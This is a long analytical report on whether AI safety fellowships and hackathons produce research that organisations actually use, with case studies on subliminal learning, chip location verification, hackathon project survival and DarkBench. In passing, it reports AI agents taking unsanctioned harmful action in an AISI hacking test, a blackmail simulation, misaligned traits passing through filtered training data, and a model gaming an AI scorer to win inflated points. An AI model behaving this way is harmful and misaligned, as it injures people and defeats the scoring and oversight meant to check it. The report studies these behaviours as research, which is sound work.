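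AI agents have also done harm outside simulations. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in a routine test of hacking ability had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. The incident cannot confirm what the fellows found, because these conditions were unusual and the behaviour was not blackmail, but it makes harmful behaviour by agents harder to dismiss as confined to fictional scenarios.

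The blackmail study is a poor guide to how often a deployed model will act against its users, and a company would be making a mistake if it based its policy on the blackmail rate in the simulation. The DeepMind work shows that a contrived test is better used to compare two ways of training a model, since it can reveal a difference between them even if the scenario will never occur.

### Subliminal learning

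AI companies often train new models on text written by older ones. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether the older model's traits carry over to the new one. They had a teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, write only sequences of numbers, then trained a student model on them. The student came to prefer owls too, although its training data never mentioned them.

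Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers had carefully filtered the data. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had started from the same base model. This is relevant to developers deciding whether filtering is enough to make a suspect model's output safe to train on, and which model to use as the teacher.

*Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that they do not know how the transmission works and that the traits they tested, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple.

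*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is. LoRA reduces the compute needed to fine-tune a model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If the effect depends on LoRA, a company that retrains the whole model has less to worry about. But the paper concentrates on models that anyone can download, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and it remains unclear whether the effect in those models depends on LoRA.

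By contrast, Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They took lists of random numbers, calculated which ones would nudge a model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite, and left some of those that pushed the other way out of the training. The model's stated favourite changed. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between two training runs with the same recipe. Long and Paulo do not know why the method works and describe the result as preliminary. Their project, which built on a result from another fellowship, came out of SPAR, a mentored research programme.

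Engels and Nanda, researchers at a large AI company, list subliminal learning among seven possible reasons why filtering fails on Gemini's training data. They found that traits pass from teacher to student in practice, but they could not identify what in the data carries them, so they have not shown that subliminal learning is the cause. On the public evidence, subliminal learning has reached the second level. Other researchers have replicated, disputed and extended it within about sixteen months, which is quick.

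### Tools for tracing a model's steps

Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, worked on open-source tools for circuit tracing, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. The tools produce attribution graphs, which diagram some of the internal steps that led a model to a particular output. A researcher can form a hypothesis from the graph and test it by strengthening or weakening one of the model's internal features. If the feature mattered in the way the graph shows, the output should change.

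A tool of this kind helps answer questions only through the later studies it makes easier, so its value depends on how many people run such studies and what they learn. Anthropic reports that the release has enabled researchers to trace circuits on the models it supports, but does not say how many have done so or name a decision that followed. The number of published studies that used the tools would be a fair measure of the second level. The third level would require something more, such as a developer routinely checking attribution graphs before releasing a model.

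### How much credit the programme deserves

Experienced researchers closely supported the fellows in every one of these cases. Anthropic's mentors pitch the ideas, and when Anthropic announced the fellowship it wrote that mentors would "lead projects". Work on Petri could also build on Anthropic's earlier use of automated auditing agents on its Claude 4 models. Two of the subliminal learning paper's eight authors were fellows, and the others came from Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center, Warsaw University of Technology and Truthful AI, a research group led by Owain Evans, one of the mentors.

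Even if every idea came from a mentor, the fellowships contributed by supplying people to do the work. A senior researcher may have ten good ideas and time for two, so most of the ideas might have gone no further without the fellows.

This kind of work does not always need a fellowship. In the year before it launched its fellowship program, Anthropic completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators and published many of them at leading conferences. Some of the best fellowship projects might have been done through similar collaborations, in which case the program at most produced the results sooner or improved them.

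A fellowship can affect a decision just by producing a result sooner, so the credit it deserves depends on when the decision was made. Suppose that without MATS, Anthropic's own staff would have finished the rapid-response study nine months later, in August 2025. That would have been too late for the release of Opus 4 in May, so MATS would deserve full credit for whatever the study contributed to that release. It would deserve almost none for what the study contributed to the release of a model in 2026.

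The companies could find out more about this than they have published. Mentors pitch more projects than fellows can take on, and Anthropic could check what became of the rest. If staff completed most of the unchosen projects within a year anyway, the fellowship mainly saves time, but if nearly all of them were dropped, it produces research that would not otherwise exist. The comparison would be imperfect because fellows presumably choose the more promising ideas, which staff would also be most likely to pick up. It would still be better evidence than the author lists and acknowledgements available now.

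Credit is also hard to divide between programmes. When Anthropic announced the second version of Petri, it named both its own fellowship and MATS as the tool's origin, but when it announced the third, it mentioned only its own fellowship. Someone who read only Anthropic's publicity would give its fellowship too much credit and MATS too little, both for Petri and for the rapid-response paper. People often go through several programmes in turn, so two organisations can each truthfully count the same paper as a success.

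Kai Fronsdal is the first author of Petri's original release and also an author of AISI's second sabotage study. Outsiders cannot tell how far AISI's continued use of Petri reflects the quality of the tool and how far it reflects having one of its makers on the team. The distinction may not matter much to a funder, but it does matter for the choice between paying for results and paying for training, because here the training may be part of the reason the result is in use.

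### From successes to a success rate

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in August 2025 that he had often thought of such programmes as useful mainly for the skills they give participants, but that the quality of the research had really impressed him. His example was subliminal learning. He was not a neutral reviewer, since he was encouraging people to apply and works for the company that runs the fellowship, but it is still informative that someone close to the programme had expected less.

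A reader replied that two papers from the same round were not really about safety. One showed that some models do worse on certain problems when they reason for longer, and the other offered a way to train models without human labels, which could help make any model more capable. A defender of the fellowship thought it was a good ratio for one paper in six to fall outside safety and another to serve both safety and capabilities, because research depends on a few successes and projects often lead to unplanned results. They were right to argue about the round's whole output, because the five results above are the ones that Anthropic chose to advertise.

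Those five are weak evidence about the rest, as a rough calculation shows. Anthropic says at least 130 fellows have published work from its program. The three projects for which it names the fellows had two each, so 130 fellows might mean about 65 papers. Two results are documented as being in regular use, but the jailbreak defence came from MATS, which leaves only Petri, or about 1.5% of the 65. The true share could be many times higher, because a company has little reason to announce that a fellow's finding led it to drop a plan, and because some papers are too recent for anyone to have used them. It could also be lower for fellowships in general, since few of them have mentors who work in the same offices as the people who release the models.

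A better estimate would start from a random sample. Anthropic publishes a full list of its fellows' projects, so an outsider could draw thirty, trace each one as far as the documents allow, and ask the mentors whether anybody had acted on it. The sample would leave out fellows who never published, and mentors might overstate how much their own projects were used. But it would include papers that nobody used, which a list of successes omits.

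## Policy and strategy results from fellowships and sprints

Public documents do not show that governance fellows' results reach the fourth level of uptake more often than technical results do, even though governance fellows write mainly for people who make decisions. Six cases are documented well enough to trace. The best known did not come from a fellowship. The other five came at least partly from a fellowship or a sprint, but no public record shows that any of them changed what a government, funder or company did.

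Six cases from three organisers are too few to estimate a success rate. They also include no work by fellows of GovAI, Pivotal or RAND, and work from those programmes may have had other effects.

### The chip-location paper

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers still get some of them into China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that runs a three-month fellowship, published Asher Brass's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which proposes a way to detect smuggled chips. A chip exchanges a short encrypted message with a server at a known location. Because signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

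If a message from a chip in Tokyo reaches Osaka in 4.665 milliseconds, the chip is at most 933 kilometres away, which in practice rules out China. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 kilometres, and a regulator would have reason to investigate. Brass concluded that a few dozen servers would probably cover the world and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A sophisticated smuggler could still fool it, and Brass left open who would operate it and the details of the cryptography.

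In May 2025, about a year after a think tank with a fellowship published a proposal on the same subject, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) dates the Senate version to 9 May and the House version to 15 May.

Brass's paper could not have come from an IAPS fellowship, however, because it was in circulation by May 2024 and IAPS's first fellowship was a three-month programme that ended that October. IAPS's *Compute Policy* lists Brass as a researcher, and the paper's acknowledgements mention no fellowship. Anything the paper achieved is therefore evidence for ordinary think-tank work.

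### Being cited and changing a decision

The paper's relation to the Act shows how hard it is to establish that a study influenced a bill, even when the two match this closely.

A citation shows that someone knew of a piece of work or wanted its support, but not that the work influenced the decision. A council that cites a student's thesis when it resurfaces a road may have been persuaded by the thesis, or may have already decided and then looked for evidence. To tell which, an outsider needs a record of the council's earlier intentions, and needs to know whether the decision contains anything that could only have come from the thesis and whether others were giving the same advice.

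Little in the Chip Security Act points to Brass in particular. The Act does not prescribe any one method of location verification, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) found about four options in the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, including timed messages and on-site audits. Brass also suggested that chip companies try the technology voluntarily, whereas the Act would require them to adopt some mechanism.

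Congress also had other sources of advice, and Bill Foster, one of the House sponsors, could have arrived at the bill without any think tank's help. He is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. He told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. He also cited credible reports of smuggling, some of them not public.

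The paper may have mattered more to people who doubted that such checks were practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is right, Nvidia's private assurance was more convincing than any outside study could be. Outside estimates are most useful to officials when the people who know the answer have not shared it.

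A missing citation is also weak evidence, because a legislator's aide may use a paper's argument in a briefing without citing it.

### What policy fellows have contributed

According to IAPS's published account of its first cohort, several of the twelve members worked on decisions with an identifiable decision-maker. Amin Oueslati and Jonathan Schmidt worked on the European Union's Code of Practice for makers of general-purpose AI models. Oueslati led the non-profit The Future Society's contribution on how companies should identify and reduce risks, and Schmidt analysed drafts of the rules on monitoring models after release. Christopher Covino wrote recommendations on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, on a bill called the Secure AI Act, and for an advisory board at the Department of Homeland Security. Tereza Zoumpalova led a public consultation of civil society groups before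 the 2025 AI summit in Paris.

This work was aimed at the right people, but IAPS does not identify any passage of the code, the guidance or the bill that changed as a result. It lists what the fellows submitted and which jobs they took next. The European code would be the easiest to check because it went through several drafts. A researcher could look for a provision that The Future Society proposed after one draft omitted it and that appeared in the next. Even a match would leave some doubt, since other organisations may have asked for the same thing. Zoumpalova's consultation came closest to practical use because it was part of the preparations for the summit, but IAPS does not report what the organisers did with the answers.

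Another member of the cohort, Tao Burga, studied mechanisms built into AI chips and, with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, co-wrote a paper on their value to American chip companies. Burga then joined the Institute for Progress, another think tank, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes him as an expert on verification. Chip location does have a connection to a fellowship, then, through a person who kept working on the subject. Burga's later role in the debate is better documented publicly than any use of the paper he wrote as a fellow.

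ERA's *Alumni outcomes* mostly covers careers and names one policy report. In 2023 Claire Dennis studied what role the United Nations might play in governing AI, and wrote up the results with collaborators from the Simon Institute and UN University. Having a co-author inside the UN system gave Dennis a better route to officials than most fellows have. But ERA doesn't mention the UN using the report, so on the available evidence it remains at the first level.

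### Two sprints on policy questions

Apart Research says that a 2023 hackathon it organised with the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, contributed to a high-profile report. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which catalogues what could go wrong when many AI agents interact, partly confirms this by stating that its case studies were "partially generated" at the event.

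The report contains three new experiments, though Hammond and colleagues do not say which, if any, began at the hackathon. In one, they trained one copy of a model on American driving rules and another on Indian rules, then had an ambulance approach both from behind. The two blocked its path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. In another, a model repeatedly rewrote news articles, which gradually became less accurate. In the third, a model had to write film reviews for a score. When told that another AI would score it, about 4% of the time the model tricked the scorer into awarding 1,000 points out of 10. It never tried this when told that a human would score it.

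These results are vivid, but they were meant to illustrate risks, not to decide anything. Hammond and colleagues ran new experiments where they could find neither a historical example nor a published result for a risk. If the driving models had cooperated perfectly, the report would have needed another example, but the risk would probably have stayed on the list. The hackathon's work reached the second level because other researchers built on it. The project grew out of discussions with members of what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body, but what the institute later did with the report is not public.

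Another sprint, which Apart held over three days in 2024, aimed to produce demonstrations of AI's risks to democracy for people who work on policy. About 60 people submitted 23 entries. One of the four winning teams targeted the system through which US federal agencies collect public comments on proposed rules. The team used AI to generate large numbers of realistic comments and to forge letters from influential organisations, complete with letterhead. In a survey of 38 people, respondents were often unsure which comments were genuine. Other winning entries included a tool that could either correct or amplify misinformation and a simulation of AI agents that start to spread falsehoods near an election.

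The judges were impressed, and one suggested turning the comment project into a paper. There is no public sign that any agency or legislator saw the demonstration or acted on it.

A demonstration like this provides little information if everyone expects it to work. By 2024, few people who followed AI would have been surprised that a language model could write a plausible letter to a government agency. An agency deciding whether to check commenters' identities would need to know how many forgeries its staff miss, how much the checks would cost, and how many genuine commenters they would deter. A demonstration can still change a decision by drawing attention to a problem that an official has ignored, but its effect then depends on who sees it. Apart's DarkBench, a test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, led to an invitation to advise the EU AI Office.

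### Why strategic questions resist short formats

Anthropic's researchers could test their jailbreak defence by counting the attacks that still got through, but strategic questions rarely have such a measure. Ulysse Richard, another IAPS fellow, mapped the steps that governments could realistically agree on to make each other's AI development more predictable. A fellow can study past arms-control treaties and interview diplomats, but nobody can test whether a step is realistic until governments negotiate. Two careful researchers could produce different lists, and an official would have no experiment to choose between them.

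The evidence is also indirect. Two more fellows in that cohort, Romeo Dean and Christian Chung, studied how far major powers could monitor each other's AI progress and how this might affect their relations. Much of the best evidence on monitoring is secret, and the question about relations concerns treaties that do not exist yet. Hammond and colleagues had a similar difficulty with technical evidence, because some of the dynamics they describe, such as groups of agents developing goals that no single agent has, are hard to test with current systems even in toy settings.

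Some parts of governance are easier to measure. Anyone with a chip and a few servers can test how accurately the timing of messages reveals the chip's location, and Apart Research has held a hackathon on technical AI governance that covered tracking AI hardware. But in making its choice, Congress also has to weigh the cost to American companies, China's likely response and the chance that customers will switch to other suppliers, which no weekend experiment can measure.

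Access to officials takes time as well. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* starts with two weeks of briefings, training and meetings in Washington, which leaves ten weeks for the project. In that time, a newcomer must learn who is responsible for a decision, what they already know and when they have to decide, and then persuade them to read something. A placement inside government avoids much of this work. A policy fellow placed in a ministry by UKRI, Britain's public research funder, reports that colleagues there have widely used the fellow's exercises. This is the fellow's own account, but few fellowships outside government can document any practical use of their policy work.

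Many programmes do not start from an official's question. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* invited fellows to do independent research "on a topic of their choice". That may be good training, but it makes it less likely that somebody is waiting for the results.

### Decisions with dates

The best argument for short policy work is that governments often have to decide by a fixed date with little help. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* says decision-makers often lack a full picture of their options and that expertise inside government is scarce. GovAI has an interest in making this claim because it exists to supply that expertise, but the claim is plausible for a field as new as AI policy.

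A memo can help such an official without reporting any new finding. The value-of-information formula assumes a fixed list of options, but a memo can also improve the decision by adding a good option or showing that a favoured one would not work. Either may take a few days of careful reading.

Laiba Rehman, who has no legal experience, found a flaw in the Chip Security Act. The bill allows "periodic" audits as a way of checking on chips, but Rehman pointed out that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a smuggler can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. The point is narrow and clear enough that a drafter could act on it in an afternoon. But Rehman published it on 18 November 2026, with the final text due in December, and thought it was probably too late to change another flaw, the bill's long deadlines. The analysis would have been much more useful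 in March, while the committee was still working on the text.

IAPS has arranged its fellowship partly around such timing. It usually places fellows in a supervisor's existing work and expects them to respond to "priority policy windows". Fellows on its applied track have collaborated on policy memos and helped to evaluate grant applications. Advice on a grant can directly inform a funder's decision, but outsiders can't trace its effect. Some fellows also arrive with contacts. Yvette Bourcicot, a former senior official in the US Department of the Army, used the fellowship to work on implementing state AI safety laws. Someone with that experience can reach officials quickly, but might also have advised them without a fellowship. Three months is often not enough, since more than half of the last cohort extended their stay by 4 to 12 weeks.

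The Chip Security Act may soon create a decision that a short project could inform. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Act was one of three chip bills under consideration in November, so it may well be one of those attached. If it becomes law with the committee's wording, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips and will have to choose which kinds to accept. IAPS's next fellowship runs from 22 February to 14 May 2027, and its recent mentors include Onni Aarne, a specialist in location verification. A fellow who tested the permitted mechanisms against each other during the fellowship could give the department results about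 six months before it had to choose.

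## What becomes of projects from open weekend hackathons

A hackathon team has two or three days, so its work usually matters only if somebody continues it or uses the report afterwards, whereas a fellow with three months can sometimes reach an official before a deadline. Researchers have followed up thousands of hackathon projects, mostly from student software events, and found that few teams keep working for long. There is less evidence about AI safety hackathons.

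### How long teams keep working

The follow-up studies rely on Devpost, where teams describe their projects, and GitHub, where they store their code. GitHub dates every commit, or saved set of changes, so researchers can check whether a team changed its code after the event.

Erin Hoffman did this for 73 student hackathons held in North America in autumn 2017. The paper is in *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events*, a collection edited by Pe-Than and Nolte (2018). *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020) used a different set of 73 events from spring 2018, about 70% of them at universities. The largest study, by Lukas McIntosh and Caroline Hardin, covered American student events in 2018 and 2019. Wilson (2021) reviewed that study in *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* and gave "probably not" as the short answer to the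 title's question.

| Study | Projects | Period checked | Projects with any code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman | 4,637 | From the end of the event to January 2018 | 11.5% |
| Hoffman, public code only | 2,506 | The same | 21.2% |
| Nolte and colleagues | 592 | Any time after the event | 35.3% |
| Nolte and colleagues | 592 | After about a week | 17.1% |
| Nolte and colleagues | 592 | After five months | 3.6% |
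| McIntosh and Hardin | 11,889 | After six months | 7% |

The short-term figures differ partly because the researchers counted differently. To get 11.5%, Hoffman counted every project without public code as finished, and collected the data only weeks after the last events, so some teams had little time to return to their work. Nolte and colleagues left out projects with incomplete profiles, which may have removed the least committed teams. The long-term figures are closer together, with about 4 to 7% of projects still showing any activity five or six months after the event.

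Individual events vary widely around the averages. At Purdue University's hackathon, 32.4% of projects had a later code change, while at eight of Hoffman's 73 events no project did.

### What a code change measures

A commit after the hackathon is weak evidence that a project continued, because it may only correct a typo or tidy the code to show an employer. The absence of commits is also ambiguous, because a team may have moved its work to another site, started over or finished what it set out to do.

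This measure can miss projects that continue without their original members, as a study of five teams at Microsoft's 2017 company hackathon shows. Pe-Than, Nolte and four colleagues interviewed the teams before the event, just after it and four months later. About 70% of the members had meant to continue with their projects. Two of the five projects continued, but with none of their original members.

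In both cases another group at Microsoft took over the work. One group was already planning similar software when someone told it about the hackathon team's version. The other saw the project as a useful addition to its own product. A third project also fitted an existing product, but nobody took it on because there was "no immediate demand". A researcher who checked only the original teams' files could have counted all five projects as abandoned.

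Another way to measure survival is to look for copies of a project's code elsewhere. In *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code*, Imam, Dey and colleagues (2021) identified about 580,000 code files that teams from 22,183 projects had written during their events, then searched for copies in a large archive of open-source software. They found 28.8% of the files in at least one other project. By this measure, hackathon code seems to last much longer than the commit counts suggest.

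Most of this reuse was minor, however. Nearly 60% of hackathon projects had none of their code reused. Of the files that were reused, 58% appeared only in small projects and 9% in large ones, even though a project needed only seven contributors, or 15 users who had bookmarked it, to count as large.

The search also counted only exact copies, so it would have missed a developer who borrowed the idea and rewrote the code. Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *One-off Events?*, point out that some of the files are "template code", such as the standard files many programmers use to start a project. Copies of such files are weak evidence that anyone wanted the team's idea. Mahmoud and colleagues also surveyed hackathon participants. Most had done little to encourage reuse and did not know whether it had happened. They were satisfied with their projects but had little intention of continuing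 them.

### Which projects last

Nolte and colleagues also compared the teams that continued with those that stopped. In the first week, teams were more likely to keep working if they had started coding before the event (which roughly doubled the odds), if their project combined many technologies, or if they had won one of only a few prizes at a large event.

None of these factors predicted which projects would last for months. Long-lived projects tended to have teams with varied skills that suited the technology. Those teams were also more likely to have said they would look for users or funding, or start a company. More than half of all teams said they intended to continue, but that general intention did not predict whether their projects lasted. Teams that made frequent changes in the first week were somewhat more likely to stop later, perhaps because they were polishing a prototype instead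 of looking for people who needed it.

These are correlations, and Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that prizes may simply have gone to projects that were good enough to continue anyway. Some of the effects are also smaller than they sound. A one-unit increase in the variety of skills went with a 71% lower risk of stopping, but the scores ran only from 0 to 0.8, so no two teams differed by a full unit.

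Even so, the findings fit the Microsoft interviews. In both studies, wanting to continue was not enough, and projects did better when the team, or somebody who saw its work, found a place for the project outside the hackathon. This suggests that, for research meant to inform a decision, having a reader who can use the answer matters more than enthusiasm or a prize.

### From weekend reports to published papers

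Apart Research says participants had submitted 485 research reports at its 45 hackathons by November 2025. It also counts 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed papers. The number of papers is 4.5% of the number of reports, which looks similar to the long-term survival rate of student software projects, although a peer-reviewed paper takes far more work than a single code change.

The true share of hackathon reports that lead to a paper could be higher or lower than 4.5%, because the two numbers behind that figure do not describe the same set of projects. Apart lists the papers as output of its fellows and does not say how many of the papers began at a hackathon. A fellow may have joined because of one project and published another. Peer review can take most of a year, so a report from autumn 2025 had almost no chance of becoming one of the 22 papers. The count may also leave out papers that participants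 published without Apart's help.

Apart's costs are low. It estimates that a new hackathon for more than 300 people costs about $12,500, supporting one participant in the follow-on Studio about $1,000, and supporting a fellow about $5,000. At those prices, 45 hackathons, 45 Studio participants and 105 fellows would have cost about $1.1 million, or roughly $50,000 per peer-reviewed paper. By comparison, one ten-week place at the rates Anthropic offered its fellows would cost $73,000. But Apart's figures leave out participants' time and the free computing that its partners provide, so the comparison makes Apart look cheaper than it is.

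The number of papers is also a poor measure of whether anyone used the work. Two projects that people often cite as successes show how widely a result can spread and how hard it is to attribute that spread to the hackathon.

### One neuron in GPT-2

A hackathon team investigated how GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, chooses between "a" and "an". The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so to make this choice it has to anticipate the word that comes after.

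The team compared a prompt about an apple, which should lead to "an", with a similar prompt that should lead to "a". They then swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the two to see which parts changed the answer. Finding a suitable prompt was difficult because the smallest version of GPT-2 rarely preferred "an", so the team switched to a larger version.

*We found an neuron in GPT-2* reports that a single neuron in GPT-2 Large is crucial for predicting the word "an". A neuron is a small unit of the network that becomes more or less active depending on the text so far. This neuron's weights closely match the model's internal representation of "an", so when the neuron is active it pushes the model towards that word. Looking for similar matches gave the team a way to find other neurons that promote one particular word. The team still could not fully answer its original question,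 because knowing which neuron produces "an" does not explain how the model works out that a vowel is coming.

A reader asked why the team had picked this task, since it was easy to study and might be the one success among many similar attempts. One of the researchers replied that the project had started in a 48-hour hackathon, that this was the first thing they had looked at, and that they had kept going because the result excited them. This answers the suspicion that the team had tried many tasks. Results from the event as a whole could still have been reported selectively, but that risk is small here because anyone can download GPT-2 and test the neuron.

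The London host of three Apart hackathons wrote on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, that OpenAI's blog had cited one team's work. The host did not name the team, but the neuron project is the most likely candidate because OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* is on the same subject. It uses a language model to explain what individual neurons in GPT-2 do. At least one later academic paper lists the project among earlier research on single neurons.

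The project is therefore a good example of a weekend idea that other researchers noticed. It is weaker evidence that a weekend is enough to produce such a result, because it is unclear from the researcher's reply how much the team did in the 48 hours and how much it added before publishing. The finding also did not affect anybody's decision, since GPT-2 was several years old and no company's choices depended on how it selects an article. The finding was valuable because it showed that researchers could trace a small piece of a model's behaviour to a single part.

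### DarkBench

DarkBench tests chatbots for "dark patterns", a web-design term for tricks, such as making a subscription hard to cancel, that steer users into doing things they did not intend. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper in 2025 for an oral presentation, which Apart says went to the top 1.8% of accepted papers. Apart also credits the paper with the invitation from the EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models.

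Few other hackathon organisers can point to a route to a decision-maker this direct. But Apart presents DarkBench as a key result of the organisation and does not say that it began at a hackathon. Without that link, DarkBench is evidence of what Apart's researchers can do with months of work and cannot be counted as a success of the weekend format. Even if the idea came from a weekend hackathon, a paper that passes peer review at ICLR takes much more than 48 hours of work.

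The invitation also went to Apart's then chief executive, Esben Kran, and concerned manipulation tests in general, so the office may have wanted Kran's expertise more than the benchmark. Apart does not report whether the office adopted DarkBench or changed any requirement because of it.

The same doubts apply to *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, Apart's critique of the cybersecurity tests that Meta designed for its Llama models. Apart delivered the critique to Meta's internal team at a conference, so it reached people who could change the tests. Apart says the critique also helped its core team get a place on a panel at the EU AI Office's first workshop on evaluations. Apart does not say whether the critique started at a hackathon or whether Meta revised anything.

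### Who attends, and what they gain

The Apart hackathon that included the Bogotá hub took place in June 2026 and drew 216 submissions. Organisers in Colombia and Mexico have published unusually detailed accounts of their sites.

The Bogotá hub received 179 applications. Of the 33 people who came on the Friday, 24 were still working on Sunday, which was a national election day. Twenty-five people submitted reports on 11 projects. Of the 13 who had answered a survey beforehand, two had published work on AI safety, and nine had at most taken a course or read about it.

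AI Safety México ran hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara, with a few people joining online. Of 106 people who registered, 65 took part, mostly students and people early in their careers. They submitted 19 projects, including a test of whether Mexican slang could get past models' safety training and a guide to auditing AI systems in use. None of the participants had done AI safety research before. Many expected to build a minimal version of a product, which the organisers call an "industry MVP mindset". The organisers noticed this in a three-hour practice round on the first day, and mentors then steered the teams towards research questions.

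Both groups report that participants learned from the events. A mentor in Guadalajara said that, by the final presentations, teams could identify where their solutions broke and what assumptions they had made. In Bogotá, participants praised the chance to work with people from other backgrounds, and one had become interested in a topic they had never expected to like. The organisers who reported these impressions are asking for money to run more events. The impressions also date from the days around each event, so they do not show how long the interest lasted.

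The quality of the reports is harder to judge. Judges placed six of Bogotá's 11 projects in the top fifth of all submissions, and the hub won four of the 13 awards. Apart had reserved the six winning places by region, three of them for Latin America. Of Mexico's 19 projects, one reached the top fifth and four the top half, where an average group of that size would have had nine or ten. The ranking only compares submissions with each other, and many of the other entrants were probably beginners too, so a high place does not mean that an experienced researcher would rely on the result.

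A few projects and people did continue. One Mexican team, which had studied how a middle-sized power could use regulation to protect its sovereignty over AI, went on to Apart's fellowship. The Mexican organisers say that three research centres and the state government of Jalisco have engaged with the work, but don't say how. In Bogotá, the organiser and one of the speakers are discussing a research group on AI control. Apart had not yet chosen which teams to take further when the organiser's account appeared.

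The local sites cost little to run. Bogotá spent about $104 per participant, or $310 per finished report, and the Mexican hubs, which had free venues, spent about $35 per participant. These figures exclude Apart's central costs and the organisers' unpaid work, which took three months in Mexico. Bogotá's organiser concluded that the hub had enough talent and money but too little of the organiser's time, both for preparing the event and for helping people continue afterwards.

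### Projects that are meant to stop

The archive studies invite the criticism that hackathons produce little of lasting value, because almost all their projects are abandoned early. Apart responds that this filtering is intentional, because it would rather concentrate support on the most promising people and projects than take everyone through the whole programme. Those who leave still have some research experience and a finished report.

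This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Most hackathon ideas do not deserve six months of work, but if the weekend is a filter, it has to select better than cheaper methods do. At $12,500 each, 45 hackathons cost about $560,000. That is roughly $5,400 for each of Apart's 105 fellows, slightly more than Apart spends on supporting a fellow afterwards.

Participants bear a larger burden. If each of the 5,000 worked for 20 hours, they contributed 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Filling in an application form would have taken a small fraction of that time but taught them much less. Wilson makes a similar point about student hackathons, which many people attend to make friends and learn how to work on shared code. What happened to the code afterward cannot show whether they succeeded. At Microsoft, three of the people interviewed were promoted after the hackathon, partly because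 they took part.

The filter argument supports hackathons mainly as a way to find people, and less as a way to answer the questions those people work on. When a team leaves after the weekend, work on its question usually stops, even if someone elsewhere would have liked the answer. Microsoft's two surviving projects continued because another group in the same company wanted them. A hackathon outside a company has others who want its results only if somebody commissioned the event, as when METR had participants build tasks for testing AI agents, or if a sponsor or judge happens to need one of the results.

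Survival is also a poorer measure for research than for software. An app that nobody maintains soon stops working, but a report that exposes a flaw in a safety test can be useful long after its writers have moved on. A more informative measure for AI safety hackathons is how many of the 485 reports anybody used. Very few clear cases are public: the neuron project, if it is the one OpenAI cited, and the case studies in the report on multi-agent risks. There are certainly others, since people who use a report have no reason to tell Apart. But even if forty reports had been used, more than 90% would have gone unused.

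## Short events that set out to answer one fixed question

Some organisers decide before an event what it will measure or who will use the results, instead of letting each team pick its own question. Enough public information exists to judge four examples: one-day events that recheck social science papers, a mathematics contest that produced a human score for comparison with AI models, a hackathon that collected test tasks for METR, and an exercise linked to NIST in which researchers attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses.

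All four produced something that an identifiable organisation could have used. There is no public record that any of them changed a decision, though a journal retracted a paper after the organisers of the paper-checking events reproduced it. The paper-checking events are the largest of the four examples and have the most data, but they are not about AI safety.

### Rechecking published papers in a day

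The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who check published work, runs one-day events called Replication Games. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a *Nature* study led by the institute, describes the procedure. About three weeks before the event, each team chooses one paper from a shortlist of around five in its field and starts studying the data and code that the original researchers posted. Team members run the code to see whether it gives the published numbers, and they try reasonable alternative analyses, such as a different set of control variables, to see whether the conclusion still holds. After the event, they submit a report in a standard format.

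The study covers 110 papers, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. Participants in 11 Replication Games did some of the checks, and researchers recommended by the institute's editors did the rest. The checkers could reproduce the published results 85% of the time. They found coding errors in about 25% of the papers, not counting trivial problems such as a missing software package. A few errors were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations in the data, or code that mislabelled who had received the treatment under study.

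In the alternative analyses, which were a harder test, 72% of the estimates that had been statistically significant stayed significant and kept the same direction. The rate was 78% when checkers redefined the main explanatory variable but only 45% when they changed how the outcome was measured.

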